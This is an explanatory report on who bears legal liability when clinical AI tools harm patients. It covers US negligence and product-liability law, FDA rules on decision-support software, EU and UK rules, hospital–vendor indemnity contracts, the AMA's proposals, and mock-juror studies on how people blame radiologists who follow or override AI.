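In this case, the deputy keeps the tool on and accepts the remaining risk until the committee's urgent meeting on Monday. The CISO answers for keeping the connection closed and checking the tool's files every day. The CMO answers for having nurses compare the tool's scores with a simple warning score they calculate from vital signs. If the security team finds an unexplained change, the tool is switched off at once.

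On Monday the committee extends the acceptance until the date the vendor has promised to deliver the correction. If the vendor misses that date, the acceptance expires and the committee has to decide again. Without an expiry date, a ten-day exception could easily last for months.

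## Legal liability of clinicians, hospitals and vendors

A hospital can decide who is responsible for an AI tool, but that decision doesn't bind an injured patient, who can sue anyone whose conduct or product may have caused the harm. In the United States, state law governs most of these claims, so the same error can have different legal outcomes in Alabama and Pennsylvania. Nearly all of this law predates clinical AI, so lawyers often have to guess how a court will apply it.

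### Three kinds of claim

A claim against a clinician is normally for negligence. The patient has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused an injury for which a court can award money. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician in the same specialty would have done in the same circumstances, so a clinician can be wrong without being negligent. Wrong advice from an AI tool does not automatically excuse a clinician, because the court still asks whether a competent clinician would have followed it.

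A hospital can be vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, meaning that it is liable even if its managers did nothing wrong. Many US doctors are independent contractors, but a court may still hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed that the doctor was its employee. A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that hospitals must keep facilities and equipment safe, choose competent doctors, oversee the care they give, and adopt and enforce adequate rules. Not every state recognises all four duties, but they apply well to AI. A hospital that never tested a tool on its own patients, or ignored monitoring results that showed a fault, could have breached its duties to keep equipment safe and to adopt and enforce adequate rules.

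A patient's lawyer could cite the Joint Commission's voluntary AI guidance to show what a careful hospital does. The guidance recommends local validation and monitoring, according to AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*.

A claim against the vendor is usually for product liability, which covers three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one copy differ from its design, such as a corrupted model file at a single hospital. A design defect makes every copy unreasonably dangerous, and in many states the patient has to show that a safer design was feasible. A warning defect is the vendor's failure to disclose a risk it knew or should have known about.

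Vendors have some defences that doctors lack. US courts have often doubted whether software on its own is a "product". Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a medical product normally has to warn only the doctor, who is supposed to pass on the relevant warnings to the patient. Federal law also blocks many state claims about devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. This defence helps few AI vendors, because most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, a lighter process that usually leaves state claims intact.

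### One missed cancer

Suppose a 60-year-old woman has a chest X-ray for a persistent cough. The image shows a small tumour partly hidden behind her heart. A radiologist employed by the hospital reads the X-ray with an AI tool that marks suspicious spots, and reports it as normal. Fourteen months later, a scan shows that she has advanced lung cancer.

In the first version of the case, the radiologist notices a faint spot and plans to recommend a CT scan, but drops the idea when the tool marks nothing. In the second, the tool marks the tumour and the radiologist dismisses the mark as a blood vessel.

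| Claim against | Radiologist followed wrong advice | Radiologist overrode correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Succeeds if a competent radiologist would have recommended the CT scan anyway | Succeeds if a competent radiologist would have recognised the tumour or checked the mark |
| Hospital, for its employee | Succeeds if the claim against the radiologist does | Succeeds if the claim against the radiologist does |
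| Hospital, for its own conduct | Possible if it knew the tool was weak in this area and didn't tell radiologists | Possible if it left the tool producing so many false marks that staff routinely dismissed them |
| Vendor | Possible if a safer design was feasible or the vendor hid a known weakness | Unlikely, because the tool found the tumour |

The radiologist could be held liable in both versions. In the first, the most damaging evidence would be a record that the radiologist had noticed the faint spot. Software that asks doctors to record their answer before they see the AI's would create that record. This may still be good practice, but it also documents each time a doctor abandons a correct answer.

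If a radiologist dismisses an AI tool's mark on what turns out to be a tumour, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the marked image. The radiologist's best reply is that the tool marks a lot of harmless spots. If only 5% of its marks turn out to be cancer, dismissing most of them is correct, and the jury should judge this dismissal by what the radiologist could see at the time. A short note of the reason, such as "vessel, unchanged since 2023", would be much better evidence than a mark closed without comment.

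If an AI tool misses a tumour behind a patient's heart, her claim against the vendor is hard to prove. A single miss doesn't establish a defect, because every detection tool misses some tumours. Her case would be much stronger if the tool had found 92% of tumours elsewhere in the chest but only 55% of those behind the heart in the vendor's own tests, and the vendor had published only the overall figure. To find that out, her lawyers would need the vendor's internal documents and an expert to interpret them, which can cost more than a modest claim is worth.

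The patient also has to prove that the delay made a difference. Suppose prompt treatment would have given her a 70% chance of surviving five years, and she now has 30%. With prompt treatment she would probably have survived, which meets the usual test of "more likely than not". If the figures were 40% and 20%, she would probably have died within five years even with prompt treatment, and under the traditional rule she would recover nothing for the lost chance of survival. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance. If a court valued the full loss at $1 million, she might receive 20% of it, or $200,000, for the 20-point drop in her chance of survival.

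W. Nicholson Price and two colleagues examined a similar set of combinations in a 2019 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They concluded that the law at the time protected doctors who followed standard care, whatever the AI recommended. That gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, and so to lose its benefit when its recommendation is better than standard care. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price's team advised doctors to learn when to use an algorithm and how much confidence to place in it. The advice is sensible, but doctors can follow it only if the vendor discloses how the tool performs.

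### How few US cases there are

US courts have decided very few cases about patients injured by clinical AI. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a family's wrongful-death claim in Alabama over software that screened patients for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the developer liable, because its licensing agreement, which the patient had not negotiated, left final medical decisions to doctors. Other courts may not rule the same way, but the case explains why so many vendors include similar terms in their licences.

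In a 2024 article for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University looked for guidance in a wider set of more than 800 injury cases. Most concerned ordinary software, and many had nothing to do with healthcare. Dinerstein, in *When A.I. Fails Patients, Who's Accountable?*, quotes their description of the resulting signal as "somewhat faint". Ordinary software is also an imperfect guide because an engineer can often find the faulty line in a conventional program, while a neural network may have no such line for a patient to show the jury.

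The two patients who allegedly had strokes after sinus surgery with the TruDi navigation system have sued in Texas. They will have to show that the AI caused the damage, rather than the surgeon or the older parts of the system. Other lawsuits over AI in healthcare concern recordings made without consent or insurers that refused to pay for treatment, and will do little to clarify who is liable for wrong medical output.

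The lack of judgments doesn't mean that AI rarely hurts patients. Malpractice claims take years, most are settled or dropped, and settlements are often confidential. A patient who doesn't know that a tool was involved will sue only the doctor.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for the AI systems they design, train and deploy. "You can't just hold the end user responsible," he said. Hilbert was talking about AI in general, and the Alabama decision ran against this trend, so it is too early to say whether clinical cases will follow it.

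### Which tools the FDA regulates

Whether a tool is a medical device affects what its vendor has to prove before selling it and what it has to report afterwards. The dividing line comes from a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA explained how it reads that law in guidance on clinical decision support that it revised in January 2026. Decision support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

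- it doesn't analyse medical images, signals from a device, or patterns in such signals
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines
- it gives recommendations to a healthcare professional, not to a patient
- it lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

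The X-ray tool in the example fails the first condition, so it is a device. A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the doctor the guideline and laboratory results behind the suggestion can meet all four. An alert for an emergency such as sepsis generally fails the fourth, because the doctor has no time to review its basis. AI scribes that only draft notes usually fall outside the FDA's authority because they document care and don't recommend it.

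The main change in 2026 concerned software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA's 2022 guidance expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives only one, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes an incentive to pad a good answer with poor alternatives, but also makes it easier for vendors to sell products that the FDA has not reviewed and that give doctors one fluent answer. Experiments on automation bias suggest that many doctors will accept such an answer when it is wrong.

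The fourth condition also affects liability. To avoid FDA review, a vendor must design its product so that the doctor can check each recommendation. If a patient is later injured, the vendor can cite this feature and argue that the doctor should have checked. That argument is fair when checking takes ten seconds, but much weaker when the doctor would have to read 200 pages of notes. A court that took the condition seriously would ask how long a proper review takes in practice.

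FDA status doesn't decide who wins a lawsuit. A cleared device can still be defective, and the vendor of an unregulated AI scribe can still be liable. But a patient suing over an unregulated tool has less evidence to use, because no regulator has examined the vendor's test results or collected reports of earlier failures. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new framework. A new framework would not cover software outside the definition of a device unless Congress changed the law.

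### Discrimination rules and state laws

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all US hospitals. A 2024 rule applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, hospitals and practices have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools lead to discrimination. Regulators can consider an organisation's size and what the vendor told it, so they should expect less from a rural clinic than from a university hospital.

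The duty has a gap, because the tool that underestimated Black patients' needs did not need race as an input. It used healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness, so a hospital that searched its inventory only for tools with race or sex as inputs would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but the hospital would have to compare the tool's results between groups to notice the problem.

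State laws mostly require disclosure and human review. Since January 2025, California clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to disclose this and explain how to reach a person. These requirements don't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review the records it creates, and they must tell patients that they use it.

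California exempts reviewed drafts from its disclosure requirement, even though physicians can miss most of the errors in the drafts they review. Requiring disclosure for all drafts would be safer, because a patient who knows that software drafted a reply might question a strange answer. Disclosure laws can also matter in a malpractice case, because in many states a patient can use the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence.

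### European and UK rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products, so similar AI scribes at two hospitals could fall under different rules depending on when each went on sale. A substantial update can bring an older product under the new rules.

The new directive removes several of the obstacles in the American example. It classifies software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the vendor refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link where the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, as long as the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The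 vendor can try to rebut the presumption. A vendor also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from its own updates or its failure to provide a safety update, and it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

In the first version of the X-ray case, a European patient would therefore have a better chance against the vendor than an American one. In the second version, she would have little advantage because the tool worked. Her claim against the radiologist or hospital would still depend on her own country's law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

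The EU's AI Act regulates conduct but does not itself give patients a right to compensation. Organisations that use AI systems are "deployers" under the Act. A hospital that deploys a high-risk system must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and monitor how the system performs. If the system appears dangerous, the hospital must stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which is short given that the woman in the example learned of her cancer after fourteen.

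These duties are not yet in force for most clinical tools. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in the Act, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that need outside certification, including many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

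Until then, hospitals rely on medical device law and national rules. Once the duties apply, a patient's lawyer could cite a breach as evidence that the hospital was at fault, though courts in different countries will give that evidence different weight.

In the United Kingdom, a clinician's conduct is not usually negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would support it and that opinion is logically defensible. This test could protect a radiologist who relied on a widely trusted tool, if other radiologists would have done the same. NHS hospitals are liable for the negligence of their employees, and a state-run scheme pays the claims. Product claims in Great Britain still depend on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software supplied on its own.

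### Contracts that move the cost

A hospital and its vendor can agree in advance which of them will pay if a patient sues. A hold-harmless clause is a promise not to blame the other side for certain losses. It often comes with an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the other side for losses from third-party claims. A liability cap limits how much one side can recover from the other.

Suppose the jury in the X-ray case awards $1 million and puts 50% of the fault on the radiologist, 20% on the hospital and 30% on the vendor. The hospital pays the radiologist's share as the employer. The contract then decides who bears the rest:

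| Contract between hospital and vendor | Hospital pays | Vendor pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each side bears its own share | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Vendor's liability to the hospital capped at $100,000, and the patient collects everything from the hospital | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the vendor | $1,000,000 | Nothing |

The second row applies to a state where the patient can collect the full award from any defendant. In the third row, the hospital may also have to pay the vendor's lawyers. The hospital's malpractice insurance might not cover the extra $300,000, because many policies exclude liability that the policyholder took on by contract.

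Hospitals complain that they have little choice about such terms. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists one-sided contracts among the ways vendors shift risk to healthcare organisations, and offers hospitals model clauses on performance standards, updates and liability. A large hospital system may be able to insist on these clauses, but a 60-bed hospital that wants the AI features in software it already uses probably can't. The smaller hospital is also less able to test the tool.

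Indemnities that make customers pay for a vendor's mistakes can weaken safety, because they give the vendor less financial reason to look for those mistakes, and only the vendor can correct the model for every customer. A fairer clause would make the vendor pay for faults in the model and for updates it didn't announce, and the hospital pay for using the tool outside its instructions or ignoring a warning.

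Hospitals should also be careful about what they write in their own files. The Council's guide rates a tool as medium impact if people "retain full control and review all outputs" and catch errors through validation. If a hospital gave the X-ray tool this rating while its own tests showed that radiologists missed half of the tool's errors, the patient's lawyer could use the rating against the hospital. Hospitals should keep testing and make the rating match the evidence.

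### The argument over who should pay

In an issue brief on 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) gave physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities for clinical AI. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the brief as a more detailed breakdown that builds on the association's earlier guidance on governing clinical AI. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that physicians shouldn't be expected to prevent clinical AI from harming patients when so much about the tools is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses.

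Two weeks later the association went further and called for new laws. Bettelheim lists its main demands:

- physicians should not be liable when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance
- hospitals, insurers or vendors that require the use of a particular product should be responsible for the harm its errors cause.

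The association's strongest point is that a physician may have no way to verify what information the software used, for example when a plausible treatment recommendation is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person takes the damage and the technology is spared. Her description fits doctors who sign notes that a hospital told them to produce with a scribe, on a schedule that leaves 40 seconds for checking.

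A legal shield raises problems, however. Vendors nearly always instruct doctors to check the output, so it is unclear what using a scribe "as intended" means. The shield would protect almost nobody if it excluded doctors who skim a note and sign it, but it would protect careless doctors too if a signature were enough. A patient could also end up with no one to sue if the law excuses the doctor and the vendor successfully argues that its software isn't a product. Compulsory insurance would help only if the vendor could be held liable, so a legislature that adopts the shield should also settle whether vendors can be.

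The American Medical Association (AMA) represents doctors and wants to limit their liability, but its advice recognises that they make choices about AI. The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* warns that physicians who use tools without transparency from the developer will probably increase their risk of liability. That is fair for a doctor in private practice who chooses an AI scribe, but it makes less sense for an employed doctor who finds an AI summary already in the record.

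Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform, because faults in a "black box" are hard to identify from outside. Hospitals can't inspect the model, but vendors often can't see which patients later became ill, and only the hospital knows if its nurses have started to ignore the alerts, so neither can do all of the monitoring.

The vendors' usual legal defense, which worked in Alabama, is that the doctor makes the final decision. They can also argue that hospitals choose the thresholds and the patients, and sometimes use a tool for purposes it was never designed for. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. These arguments have some merit, because heavy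 liability or regulation could keep useful tools off the market, and lawsuits don't account for the patients those tools would have saved.

The fairest way to divide liability is probably by what each party could have prevented. The vendor should pay when the model has an undisclosed weakness, the hospital when it skipped local testing or left no time for review, and the clinician when an ordinary competent colleague would have caught the error in the time available. Applying this to a real case would require the tool's original output, its version and the review log, which many hospitals don't keep.

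### How jurors and the public assign blame

Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers settle them partly based on what they think a jury would do. Several experiments have tested how a jury might decide by giving ordinary people a short description of a case.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, recruited 1,334 US adults as mock jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and was being sued. The researchers randomly varied what the AI had found, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

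| What the AI found | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI detected it | 73% | 79% |

When the AI had been right, the radiologist's legal position was much worse, by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, there was no clear protective effect, since the small differences from the first row could easily be due to chance. The radiologist in the X-ray example would therefore face more legal risk from overriding correct advice than from making the same mistake as the AI, although the patient is equally ill in both cases.

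Fear of lawsuits could push doctors to agree with AI to protect themselves. A radiologist with this fear has a reason to order a CT scan for every spot the AI marks, including the harmless ones, and patients bear the extra radiation, cost and anxiety.

Telling participants the tool's error rate reduced the effect in at least one of the two cases. When they learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 73% to 49%. Hospitals that measure their tools' false alarms therefore have evidence that could help their doctors.

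The way a radiologist works with the AI also seems to matter. In a 2026 follow-up with about 280 mock jurors, the radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. About 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The patient's outcome was the same in both cases, but participants apparently saw the second method, which takes longer, as more careful.

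In an earlier experiment on treatment rather than diagnosis, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) showed about 2,000 US adults cases in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar benefit. Price's team had expected the law to protect these doctors, so jurors may be less forgiving than legal theory suggests.

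Surveys that ask directly about blame also put the doctor first. Khullar and colleagues (2021), in *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care*, surveyed 1,007 members of the US public and 192 physicians, who could hold more than one party liable for an error involving AI:

| Who should be liable | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 66% | 57% |
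| The vendor | 33% | 44% |
| The healthcare organisation | 23% | 29% |

Even among physicians, more than half of respondents to a 2021 survey thought that the physician should be liable. Most people had not yet used a chatbot then, and opinions may have shifted since.

All of these participants spent minutes on a case that a real jury would hear for days. They didn't hear expert witnesses, see the X-ray or deliberate with one another, and in most of the cases they could blame only the doctor. A trial could easily turn out differently if the vendor were also a defendant and its licence left every final decision to the doctor.
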